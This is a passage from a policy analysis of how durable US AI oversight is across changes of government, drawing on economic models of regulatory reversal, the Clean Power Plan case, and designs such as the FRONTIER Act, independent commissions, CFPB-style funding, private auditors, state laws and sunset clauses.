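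Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when the EU adopted the act and when the Commission proposed the delay. The Commission's stated reasons included competitiveness and the late arrival of the technical standards that companies needed to comply. The 2024 elections had moved the European Parliament to the right, so politics may have contributed, but that shift was much smaller than a transfer of the American presidency. The delay also shows that postponing a statute's duties can remove much of its force before it has any effect. The act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which are closer to frontier safety, had already begun to apply in 2025.

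Britain is a less clear comparison. A Conservative government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour, which hadn't campaigned against the institute, kept it after taking power in July 2024 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name put more emphasis on crime and national security, as CAISI's would four months later. Pressure to compete for AI investment and stay close to Washington probably influenced the change more than any disagreement between Labour and the Conservatives.

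These cases suggest that some of the instability in AI oversight would remain even if American voters' trust no longer depended on which party held the presidency, because other governments are also weighing fears about safety against fears of falling behind.

### Whether trust played a part

Republican distrust may have made it easier for Trump to revoke Biden's AI order in 2025. Most Republicans doubted in 2024 that the government could regulate AI, so Trump had little reason to expect complaints from his own voters. However, most had also told pollsters in 2023 that federal regulation of AI was important. Trump also kept the institute Biden founded, which we would not expect if distrust of Biden's government had been the main cause. His choices about what to end and what to keep match industry's views much more closely than they match voters' trust.

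The trust reversal can't have caused the revocation. Republicans gained confidence in the government because Trump had returned to office, and he had promised the revocation long before his return.

Trust explains the 2026 policy change even less well. Democrats had become more doubtful about the government on AI, but Trump doesn't depend on their votes. Republicans' trust in government was falling, yet the order and the officials who defended it cited hackers and China rather than public confidence.

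Public demand is a more serious possibility, since most people already wanted more regulation. But it can't explain why the administration acted in May 2026 and not a year earlier, when concern about AI was already high. The share of people who called AI a priority for Washington rose mostly after August, too late to influence the order Trump signed in June. The rise could have influenced the accord, though, which Trump announced five weeks before the midterms. Such an accord might have appealed to a president who wanted to reassure voters without binding companies.

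Private polling or records of White House discussions could show how much public opinion mattered. Without that evidence, the thermostatic response remains a possible influence on the accord but is unlikely to have influenced the June order.

The clearest sign of distrust in the record is among officials rather than voters. The administration dismissed a CAISI director who had come from Anthropic, and in February 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" during a dispute over the company's safeguards. A testing center like CAISI needs the confidence of the officials it reports to, and their distrust could weaken it even if the polls don't change.

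Secrecy may also make voters' trust more partisan. With so little published about the testing, people have few ways to judge it other than by their opinion of Trump.

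## Whether reversals make AI less safe

A rollback of AI oversight probably makes people less safe when it destroys something slow to rebuild, such as a team of specialists or a long record of incidents. A rollback that only changes a rule can help or harm, because some early AI rules will turn out to be mistakes. There is little direct evidence from AI, so the arguments on both sides rely mostly on economics and older fields of regulation.

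### Why companies might not invest in a rule that could vanish

Suppose a new rule requires AI developers to test every model before release. A developer can pay outside testers each year or build its own testing facility for $10 million. The facility would save it $4 million a year in fees for five years, as long as the rule stays in force. If the rule is certain to last, the facility is worth building because it saves $20 million in fees.

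Now suppose there is a 25% chance of repeal before each year's saving, and a repealed rule never comes back. The expected saving, in millions, is:

4 × (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) ≈ 9.2

That is less than the cost, so the developer doesn't build. It would build only if the yearly chance of repeal were below about 22%.

While a testing rule is in force, the public loses little if a developer hires outside testers instead of building its own facility, because the developer still has to have its models tested. After repeal, a developer that has already paid for a facility might keep testing, whereas one that hires outsiders can stop paying them right away.

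In practice, the risk of repeal comes mostly around transfers of power. Suppose the rule is safe until the presidency changes parties, then has a 60% chance of being repealed, and is safe again if it survives. The developer can build now, or wait and build only if the rule survives. The table shows savings over the same five years for both options.

| Yearly savings before the transfer | Expected gain from building now | Expected gain from waiting |
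|---|---|---|
| None | −$2 million | $4 million |
| One | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Two | $2.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Three | $5.2 million | None |

With one year to go, building would make a small profit, but waiting is better because the developer then spends the $10 million only if the rule survives. With two years to go, building now is better. Rules that a government finishes early in its term could therefore attract investment even if everyone expects the next government to repeal them. Biden's officials proposed their reporting rule for AI developers four months before he left office, which is about the worst time to attract that investment.

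Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open an option value. The standard book on it is *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $300 after costs, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

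Waiting to invest makes sense only if the company couldn't get its money back and the delay would do it little harm. Pindyck notes that companies sometimes have to invest quickly to get ahead of a competitor. AI developers probably face this pressure when they spend on data centers and new models. Revell reports that analysts expect AI capital spending to stay strong in 2027 even though new regulation looks likely. Developers are under much less pressure to be first with a testing facility. Uncertainty about policy could therefore hold back spending on safety while hardly slowing AI development.

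Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, modeled how investors respond to a reform that the government might reverse. When they expect a reversal to make them move their money out again, the reform encourages investment only if:

increase in yearly return > yearly chance of reversal × cost of moving in and out

If entering and exiting an investment costs three-quarters of the amount invested, a 10% chance of reversal discourages investment as much as a 7.5-percentage-point cut in the yearly return. At that cost, a reform that raised returns by 10 points would not encourage investment if investors put the chance of reversal above 13.3%.

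Rodrik adds that expecting a reform to be reversed can help cause the reversal, because a reform that attracts no investment is less likely to last. The same could happen to compulsory AI audits. If developers assume the requirement will be gone by 2029, few people will set up auditing firms, and few will then object when the government drops it.

### What happens to investment when policy is uncertain

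Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index by counting articles in ten American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House". They compared companies that depend on the government to different degrees. The index more than doubled between 2006 and 2012. For a company that sells a quarter of its output to the federal government, they estimated that a rise of that size was associated with a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%. The same rise was associated with a drop of 4.6 percentage points in yearly employment growth.

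The result for finance is closer to the case of AI, because the government buys very little from financial companies but regulates them heavily. These companies invested less when articles about uncertain financial regulation became more common.

Investment across the whole economy fell by about 6% after a similar rise in the index. Baker and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove cause and effect, since governments change policy in response to the economy, and a recession could cause both the uncertainty and the fall. They measured total investment and didn't separate out spending on safety.

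Uncertainty can even speed up investment. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, point out that tax rates tend to stay the same for years and then jump, and in their model this kind of uncertainty encourages investment. For example, a company that can claim a tax credit on the day it builds has a reason to build before Congress withdraws the credit.

AI rules also change in occasional jumps, but the testing facility would save the developer money only later, and only while the rule lasts, so the threat of repeal still discourages the developer from building it. If the government paid $3 million of the cost up front, the developer would spend $7 million for an expected saving of $9.2 million, and would build the facility despite the 25% risk of repeal.

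### What governments lose

Pindyck counts hiring and training among the costs that a company can't fully recover, and a government can't fully recover them either. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and AI companies can pay them far more than an agency can. A new president could reopen a closed testing office with a signature, but would struggle to get its specialists back. They face the facility builder's problem too, because they have little reason to turn down a permanent job for one at an office that may close in three years.

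Gaps in incident data are even harder to repair. If developers had to report serious incidents from 2027 to 2029, and then again from 2033, the government might receive 40 reports a year in the first period and 200 a year in the second. It couldn't tell whether incidents had risen steadily or jumped with one type of model. Companies might also have changed what they counted as an incident. By 2033 they would have retired most of the models from the missing years, so nobody could test them.

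Other governments may also stop relying on American promises. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined it in 2021 and left again in January 2026. If Washington asked another country to restrain that country's AI companies, its government might reasonably wonder whether the deal would survive the next American election. But nearly all other countries stayed in the agreement, so doubts about the United States don't always end cooperation.

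### When it helps to be able to reverse a rule

A company's reasons to wait also apply to the government. *Commitment as investment under uncertainty* treats a binding policy commitment as an irreversible investment, and finds that keeping discretion becomes more valuable to a government as uncertainty grows. The political scientist David Primo told ABC News that once a regulatory system is entrenched, "it's really hard to change it."

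Early AI rules are likely to need changing. Biden's computing threshold and Trump's hacking threshold could both look badly chosen within a few years.

Whether reversals help depends on what triggers them. Suppose a new rule is equally likely to be good or bad. A good rule is worth 6 units a year to the public, a bad one costs 4, and after one year everyone knows which it is. Over five years, the results are:

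| After the first year | If the rule is good | If the rule is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule always stays | +30 | −20 | +5 |
| The government repeals it only if it is bad | +30 | −4 | +13 |
| The government tosses a coin to decide | +18 | −12 | +3 |

Repeal based on evidence more than doubles the rule's value. Random repeal lowers it, because it ends good rules early as well as bad ones. Random repeal would help only if the average rule did more harm than good.

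Repeals that follow elections, like that of Biden's AI order, are closer to the coin toss. But someone who thinks most early AI rules are harmful could accept this argument and still welcome frequent repeals. Much of the disagreement over whether reversals make AI less safe is about whether the average rule helps or harms.

Public opinion tends to shift against the direction of policy changes, and this "thermostatic" response may also keep policy from staying at an extreme. But the response has been small and slow on business regulation, while developers release new frontier models every few months.

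### The power-plant carbon rule

One American climate rule seems to show that a rollback can do almost no harm. In 2015, under Obama, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 while opponents challenged it, and it never took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Affordable Clean Energy Rule*. Under Trump, the EPA repealed the plan and replaced it with a narrower rule for coal plants.

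Power plants met the target anyway. Their emissions were 32% below the 2005 level by 2019, according to federal figures that Daily Energy Insider reported. The Environmental Integrity Project found that they were down 38% by 2020, although the pandemic also reduced electricity demand that year.

Expectations could explain this. A power plant runs for decades, so a utility deciding in 2015 whether to repair an old coal plant had to consider the presidents who would follow Obama. It might have complied early to avoid higher costs later. According to SACE, a clean-energy advocacy group, some states started drafting plans to carry out the rule, while others bet it would never become law.

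The timing counts against this explanation. The day after the 2016 election, a SACE analyst removed all carbon regulation from the group's forecasts. If fear of the rule had been driving the decline, emissions should have fallen more slowly from then on. They fell 11% between 2016 and 2019, according to the Washington Examiner's *US power sector emissions fell 38% in past 15 years*. Combined with the 32% figure, which comes from slightly different data, this implies that the decline instead sped up, from about 2.4% a year before 2016 to 3.8% a year after it.

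Cheap natural gas explains much more. Between 2005 and 2019, coal's share of electricity generation fell from 50% to 23%, while gas's share doubled to 38%. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, attributes these changes mainly to low gas prices and found that at least 13 states had already reached the rule's goals by 2016. Rea (2018) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a strong link between emissions and gas prices. Fortune's *While Trump pushes fossil fuels, coal plants keep closing* (2020) reports that coal use fell by an estimated 18% in 2019, while the White House was trying to keep coal plants open.

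Regulation still had some influence. The Environmental Integrity Project also credits other environmental rules, which were in force and made coal plants pay for pollution controls. Some utilities may have expected a later president to bring carbon limits back. But expecting this particular rule probably had little effect.

AI safety has no obvious equivalent of the cheap gas that let utilities save money by switching to a cleaner fuel. Safety testing usually takes time and adds to a developer's expenses. Customers want reliable and secure models, so developers have some reason to test even when the law doesn't require it. They have less reason to test for rare disasters, which would mostly hurt people who aren't customers.

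### Whether AI companies are preparing for the next government

Developers kept working with the government's testing center after Trump revoked Biden's order, though no law required it. This is only weak evidence that they were preparing for a Democratic president, because the Trump administration also wanted the testing.

Hashim predicted in the newsletter Transformer on November 4, 2026, the day after the midterms, that AI companies would "tone down their regulatory opposition", partly because they were preparing for a possible Democratic president after the 2028 election. He says this has already begun, but gives no examples.

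In September 2026, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Several things could explain the change. In June, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were already asking for formal rules, according to *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (The Next Web, 2026). They were reacting to export controls on Anthropic and a government-managed launch of an OpenAI model, and they considered this improvised system worse than anything Biden had proposed. The leaders may also have become more worried about their own technology.

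Other companies and investors have kept fighting regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February that technology leaders, including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, had put $50 million into a political group supporting candidates who favor lighter rules. In May, according to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, called Trump during the campaign that stopped him from signing the first draft of his AI order. Both events came before the midterms, so they don't disprove Hashim's prediction, but they suggest that any softening was uneven.

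Companies have good reason to think about the 2028 election. Hashim complains in *Government control of AI has begun* that officials are deciding on AI releases without clear rules, and says Trump's supporters will dislike such discretion if Democrats inherit it. Steidler warns in *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation* that later orders could revoke Trump's testing framework and impose unreasonable restrictions instead. A company that fears this might prefer a law now, while a friendlier government can help write it.

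However, supporting a law costs much less than preparing for one. Suppose the testing facility in the earlier example faced no rule today but a 50% chance of one in two years. If the rule passed, the facility would save the developer $12 million over its remaining three years. The expected saving would therefore be $6 million, against a cost of $10 million. The developer would build early only if being unprepared for the rule would cost it at least another $8 million, for instance through a delayed launch. For a large developer, a delay could easily cost that much. Early compliance is therefore most likely for safeguards that take years to put in place, and least likely for those a company could buy after the election.

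### Changing a rule and losing the ability to make one

Some reversals change a rule but leave the government able to regulate. The change may be right or wrong, but the next government can correct it fairly quickly. Other reversals remove part of the government's ability to regulate, which consists of skilled staff, reliable information, legal authority and access to what it regulates.

Power plants kept reporting their emissions after the EPA repealed the carbon rule, which is how the public knows that the target was met. The EPA repealed the rule partly because it concluded that the law had never let it set limits based on changes across the whole power industry. In 2022 the Supreme Court largely agreed, so a later president could not simply restore the old rule.

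When Trump ended the AI reporting duty, the government lost some of the evidence it could have used to judge whether ending the duty was safe.

| Change to federal AI oversight | Effect on the ability to regulate |
|---|---|
| New guidance on agencies' own AI, 2025 | Small, since agencies still have to test their systems |
| End of developers' reporting duty, 2025 | Large, since the government lost compulsory information |
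| AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, 2025 | Moderate, since testing continued but expertise outside its narrower job may fade |

The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A government could rewrite its testing standards after every election and lose little if the same experienced people kept running the tests, but closing a testing center once could do more damage than several rewrites. If Trump had closed the testing center in January 2025, the government would still have had the NSA's hacking experts when Claude Mythos appeared the next year. But it would probably have had fewer people who could test a model for biological dangers, and no quick way to find more.

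## Designs meant to make AI oversight last

People who want AI oversight to last can try to protect it before they lose power by giving it legal features that make it harder for the next government to control or abolish. Political scientists call this insulation. The rules that keep opponents from misusing an agency usually also restrict the people who created it.

### Why parties tie their own hands

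Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) explains why sensible politicians create cumbersome agencies. The winners of an election could give an agency broad powers and run it themselves, but they know their opponents will eventually control it. So they write detailed rules and deadlines, and shield the agency's officials from all politicians, including themselves. The losers usually have enough votes to demand changes too, and they ask for features that keep the agency weak, such as extra hearings and appeals. Moe found both kinds of feature in the American agencies for consumer products, workplace safety and the environment.

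Rui de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002) models rival groups that compete for power over many elections. In the model, uncertainty about the next election isn't enough to make insulation worthwhile. Groups that seldom win have the most reason to insulate their programs, because a group that expects to return to power soon can rebuild its program then and would rather keep its freedom to change policy.

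For example, suppose an oversight program is worth 10 units a year to a party while that party runs it, and nothing while its opponents do. Insulation would make the program clumsier but steady, worth 6 units every year. A party that expects to govern for a share p of the time gets an average of 10p units a year without insulation, so it should insulate the program if p is below 0.6. Two evenly matched parties (p = 0.5) would both choose insulation, but neither would if it reduced the program's worth to 4 units a year.

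The result changes if a party has to rebuild the program by hiring new staff and collecting new data. If rebuilding loses a quarter of the program's value in the party's years in power, the average without insulation drops to 7.5p, and insulation is better for any party that expects to govern less than 80% of the time. This probably applies to AI testing, since its specialists are hard to replace.

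### Putting oversight into statute

Statutes have lasted longer than executive orders, and two recent proposals would put much of AI oversight into statute. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. They argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the draft's core but makes substantial changes.

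| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | CAISI, with its own statute | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Money | Up to $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | No amount set, with fees only to cover registration |
| Audits | Licensed auditors for all large developers, twice a year | Yearly audits for large developers, plus licensed assessors for the very largest |
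| Emergency orders | None listed | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
| State laws | Overrides those on AI development for three years | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports indefinitely |
| Expiry | Three years for most main provisions | None |

The description of the draft's provisions is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office and on information from the law firm DLA Piper. For the FRONTIER Act, it is based on the bill's text, which Trahan's office published.

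Obernolte had been planning since January to establish CAISI in law, MeriTalk reported, and the draft would have given the center ten times its current budget and let it pay experts above the usual government scale. The FRONTIER Act would create lasting duties for companies, but it doesn't mention CAISI. The government's own testers would have no more protection than they have now unless Congress also passed the separate CAISI bill.

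Some of the FRONTIER Act's duties would be much easier to neglect than others. The yearly audit is fairly safe because it falls due a year after the act becomes law and the auditor needs no federal license. The ongoing assessments of the very largest developers are more exposed because they would begin only after the under secretary had licensed a first assessor. An under secretary could block them by never licensing one. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, so a new president could quickly have a new one in place.

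The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The under secretary could raise that threshold, or the revenue and spending thresholds that define a "large" developer, but the bill gives no power to lower them. One administration could therefore release companies from the law with a single rule, and the next might need Congress to bring them back. But the bill requires the thresholds to capture every developer whose work poses a catastrophic risk, so a court could reject an extreme increase.

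A stronger safeguard is that state attorneys general could sue developers for breaking the federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a president's Justice Department stopped enforcing it, California or Texas could still sue. But state officials would have to opt in under regulations written by the under secretary, and a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's suit on hold, so a hostile administration might sue first and settle for very little.

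The emergency power has detailed limits of the kind Moe's theory predicts. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. Longer orders would need a full written finding, and the secretary would have to make a new finding every 90 days. Developers could ask for a hearing and later go to court. No one else in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model by another route on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

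That last rule is partly a response to improvised controls such as an export order the government used in June 2026. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the order barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the company cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. A statute can stop a president from acting arbitrarily much more easily than it can make one act. If an assessor found an imminent danger, it would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act.

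### Where the bills stand

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, labor and civil society groups opposed the draft, and the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

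The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

If the bill expires in January, its successor will face a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees Trump's veto as an opportunity for lighter rules. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

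Democrats have the most reason to insulate AI oversight, but they can't do it alone. They will control Congress while Trump's appointees run every agency that might enforce the law, so they have a motive to write detailed duties into it. Each added detail, however, makes Trump less likely to sign. If he did sign, later Republicans would find it harder to attack the law as a Democratic project.

### An independent commission

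Congress has often tried to protect regulators by putting in charge a commission whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, was the classic example. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and the Supreme Court upheld their protection from removal in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He didn't accuse them of anything, but told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling what was left of the 1935 decision. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises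 it. They counted writing binding rules, judging cases inside the agency and suing companies as executive power.

An AI commission that did any of those things could no longer have this protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of existing commissions without cause. The Federal Reserve kept its protection because of its distinct history, which an AI regulator doesn't share.

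The ruling leaves one opening that suits AI testing. The majority noted that some offices have only powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which help Congress to legislate and may not be executive. An office that tested models and reported the results to Congress might still have leaders whom the president couldn't fire, but it could not license auditors or suspend a model. Congress may thus be able to make an office independent or give it regulatory power, but not both. It could require developers to give the tester access and leave the Justice Department to sue those that refused. The tester would depend on the president's lawyers for enforcement, though it would reach its findings independently. No court has yet ruled on this arrangement.

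Other protections are still lawful. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and voting rules that require support from the minority party. Such rules can stop a new majority from rewriting everything, but they can also bring an agency to a halt. A president who dislikes AI oversight could fire enough commissioners to leave the commission unable to act, which amounts to a rollback if the commission has to approve or inspect things. Voting rules protect oversight only if its main duties are already in the statute and continue when the commission does nothing.

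The ruling could also affect employees below the top officials. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, called its language "exceptionally broad" and thought it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The court didn't settle that question. If she is right, the scientists at a testing center would have little more protection from the president than its director.

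Congress also runs a risk if it ignores the ruling and creates a protected commission anyway. In earlier cases the court struck down the protection but left the rest of the agency in place. Lawmakers might give a commission the power to suspend AI models, expecting it to be independent of the president, and then see the president gain control of it. They would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take the power back, because the president could veto a repeal.

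This design used to provide only limited stability. Members of the FCC had long terms, but the agency still reversed its net neutrality rules whenever its majority changed party. Protection from removal delayed a change of officeholder by months or years. It had less effect on trust, because voters who barely know a commission exists are unlikely to know who can fire its members.

### A separate source of money

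Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to enforce rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. The bureau began with more insulation from politics than almost any other agency. A single director ran it for a five-year term, with protection from removal. Its money came from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget, and the director could request up to 12% of what the Fed had spent on its own operations in 2009, adjusted for inflation.

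The protection worked for a while. Richard Cordray, the director Obama had appointed, stayed for the first ten months of Trump's presidency and kept issuing rules, although Congress canceled one. When Cordray resigned in November 2017, Trump put his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, in charge. Mulvaney soon asked the Fed for no money for the next quarter and ran the bureau from its reserves. The funding arrangement kept Congress from cutting the bureau's funding, but it didn't stop the bureau's own head from declining the money.

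In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the director's protection from removal in *Seila Law*, which Ballotpedia describes as a step toward the *Slaughter* decision. The ruling helped the bureau's supporters at first, because Biden could replace Trump's director on his first day in office. The bureau became active again without any new law, since insulation had preserved its powers and funding through four hostile years.

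The second attack went further. Trump fired Biden's director in February 2025, and the new acting head, Russell Vought, ordered staff to stop nearly all work and again requested no money from the Fed. In April the administration tried to fire about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the firings, partly because the bureau needed staff to perform tasks required by law. In July Congress cut the funding cap from 12% to 6.5% through a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

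The CFPB's separate funding protected it from Congress for 15 years but gave it little protection from a president who controlled its leadership. The specific duties in its statute mattered more in court. Lawmakers designing an AI testing center could therefore fund it automatically unless Congress votes to stop, and list in its statute the tests it must run each year.

The draft AI bill's funding would have been less secure than the CFPB's. The bill would have authorized $100 million a year, but Congress would still have had to vote for the money each time. Fees from developers and auditors would have been steadier, but a testing center that depends on fees from a handful of companies may hesitate to upset them.

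### Licensed private auditors

Some oversight could move outside the government so that it continues no matter who holds office. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors of the largest developers would report at least every six months, and the developers would have to publish redacted copies. An administration could ignore these reports, but it couldn't easily keep the public from reading them. No such legal duty backs the audits in Trump's September accord.

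The Cato Institute suggests that private auditors might also stop officials from using unfounded safety claims to block a politically disfavored developer. This could make oversight more acceptable to whichever party is out of power, because its supporters could trust the auditors even if they distrusted the president's appointees.

It is less clear whether people would trust auditors more evenly across parties. In Navigator's poll, more people chose independent experts than a new federal agency to regulate AI. The closest evidence by party is an October 2024 Pew survey about scientists, in which 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them to act in the public's interest. This wide gap has not reversed with the presidency, since Democrats also trusted scientists more during Trump's first term. A regulator that relied on experts might therefore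 have steadier support than one that relied on the president's appointees, though trust among Republicans might be somewhat lower throughout.

The public also doesn't quite see auditors as scientists, and auditors work for the companies they inspect. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of that arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work with repeat measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they inspected went on to pollute less.

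The FRONTIER Act adopts only some of this. A developer could not pay its auditor based on the audit's results, and neither could own a stake in the other. Assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry to get a license, and could lose it if they missed serious problems. But each developer would still choose its own auditor and assessor. Assigning them at random would be an easy improvement, though the pool might be small because so few organizations are qualified.

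Private auditing weakens the link between oversight and elections but doesn't eliminate it, because the government still licenses the assessors. The Cato Institute worries that companies or assessors could capture the licensing process. A new administration could also license friendlier organizations, or find reasons to revoke the licenses of strict ones. The bill limits this by listing the grounds for revocation, and an assessor could presumably challenge a bad decision in court.

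### State law as a backstop

State laws don't expire when a new president takes office. California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York followed in December with a similar law that allows only 72 hours for incident reports. By June 2026, Illinois lawmakers had passed a third, which DLA Piper expected the governor to sign. It was the only one of the three to require outside audits.

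One large state can set rules for nearly everyone. The Cato Institute complains that companies tend to treat a strict state's rules as a national standard, because running different versions of a product for different states is expensive. This is an advantage for anyone worried about federal rollbacks, and it gives developers a reason to keep investing in compliance while federal rules are weak. California's AI law also faces little risk from the next state election, because Democrats have long controlled the state's government.

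Trust is also less of an obstacle here, because trust in state government differs only slightly by party nationwide. But a Texan may dislike California's legislature and can't vote in its elections.

The drawbacks of state oversight are weaker expertise and some duplication. States have no access to classified information about weapons, and few could hire a team able to test for biological dangers. Developers also have to spend time complying with several slightly different incident rules, which doesn't make anyone much safer.

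Federal officials have tried several times to override these laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so these attempts depend on judges or Congress.

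The 2026 bills instead offer federal duties in exchange for federal control. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid what one of them, the California Democrat Scott Peters, called a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The act would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. The word "new" may lead to a dispute over whether existing state laws survive.

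Overriding state law is the bill's largest risk to durability, because if the federal government didn't enforce the federal duties, only state lawsuits under the federal law could fill the gap. Congress could reduce the risk by suspending state rules only while federal rules were in force. State rules would return if the under secretary missed a deadline or stopped reviewing reports. Companies would dislike the uncertainty, but it would give them a reason to want the federal system to work.

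### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The Great American AI Act draft would have ended its audit rules, transparency rules, override of state laws and CAISI provisions after three years. If Congress passed such a law in mid-2027, those provisions would expire in mid-2030, about 18 months into the next president's term.

Supporters of sunset clauses have a reasonable case. Nobody knows which AI rules will still make sense in 2030, and a deadline forces Congress to look at the evidence. Lawmakers who doubt a bill may vote for it if they know it will end. A renewal under the other party would also show that the rules had support beyond the people who first passed them, which might earn some trust from that party's voters.

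The danger of a sunset clause is that supporters must win a vote to keep the law, whereas without one, opponents must win a vote to repeal it. Opponents need the House, the Senate and the president to repeal a permanent law, but they need only one of the three to block the renewal of an expiring one.

| How elections turn out | Survival if the law needs renewal | Survival if the law is permanent |
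|---|---|---|
| Each of the three is independent | 22% | 94% |
| One side always wins all three | 60% | 60% |

If the results are independent, supporters win all three with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, and opponents do so with probability 0.4³, or about 6%. American elections fall somewhere between the two rows. A sunset clause does the most harm under divided government, when a permanent law would be safest. The Senate's 60-vote requirement widens the difference because it obstructs renewal as much as repeal.

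Congress has renewed some laws with sunset clauses and let others expire. It has repeatedly renewed the FAA's legal authority, sometimes tightening safety rules in the process, but the 1994 ban on assault weapons expired after ten years. Even a popular 2015 act that lets companies share information about cyberattacks lapsed briefly in October 2025 and, after short extensions, was due to expire again in September 2026. The FAA's renewals succeed partly because flights can't easily stop, whereas ending audits of AI developers would cause no such visible disruption.

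The Cato Institute, which usually prefers less regulation, considers the three-year limit perhaps its greatest concern about the draft. It objects that a complex system would depend on "volatile political winds" soon after companies and officials had built it. A three-year law would also give a developer little reason to build the $10 million testing facility described earlier if it needed several years of savings to recover the cost.

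Scheduled review offers much of the benefit of an expiry date with less risk. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date but would require the under secretary to review the framework rules every year and the thresholds every two years. Congress could go further and guarantee itself a vote on changes every few years. The old rules would stay in force if the vote failed, so opponents would get a hearing but couldn't end the rules by stalling.

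### Whether insulation costs trust

These protections may offend the voters they constrain, since people who win an election and then find that their government can't change AI policy have a reason to distrust whoever arranged it. The Supreme Court's majority made a similar argument in *Slaughter*, saying that spreading out power also spreads out accountability, so people no longer know whom to blame "and whom to fire". Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, complains that insulated officials could make rules for millions of Americans with "no meaningful check on their power".

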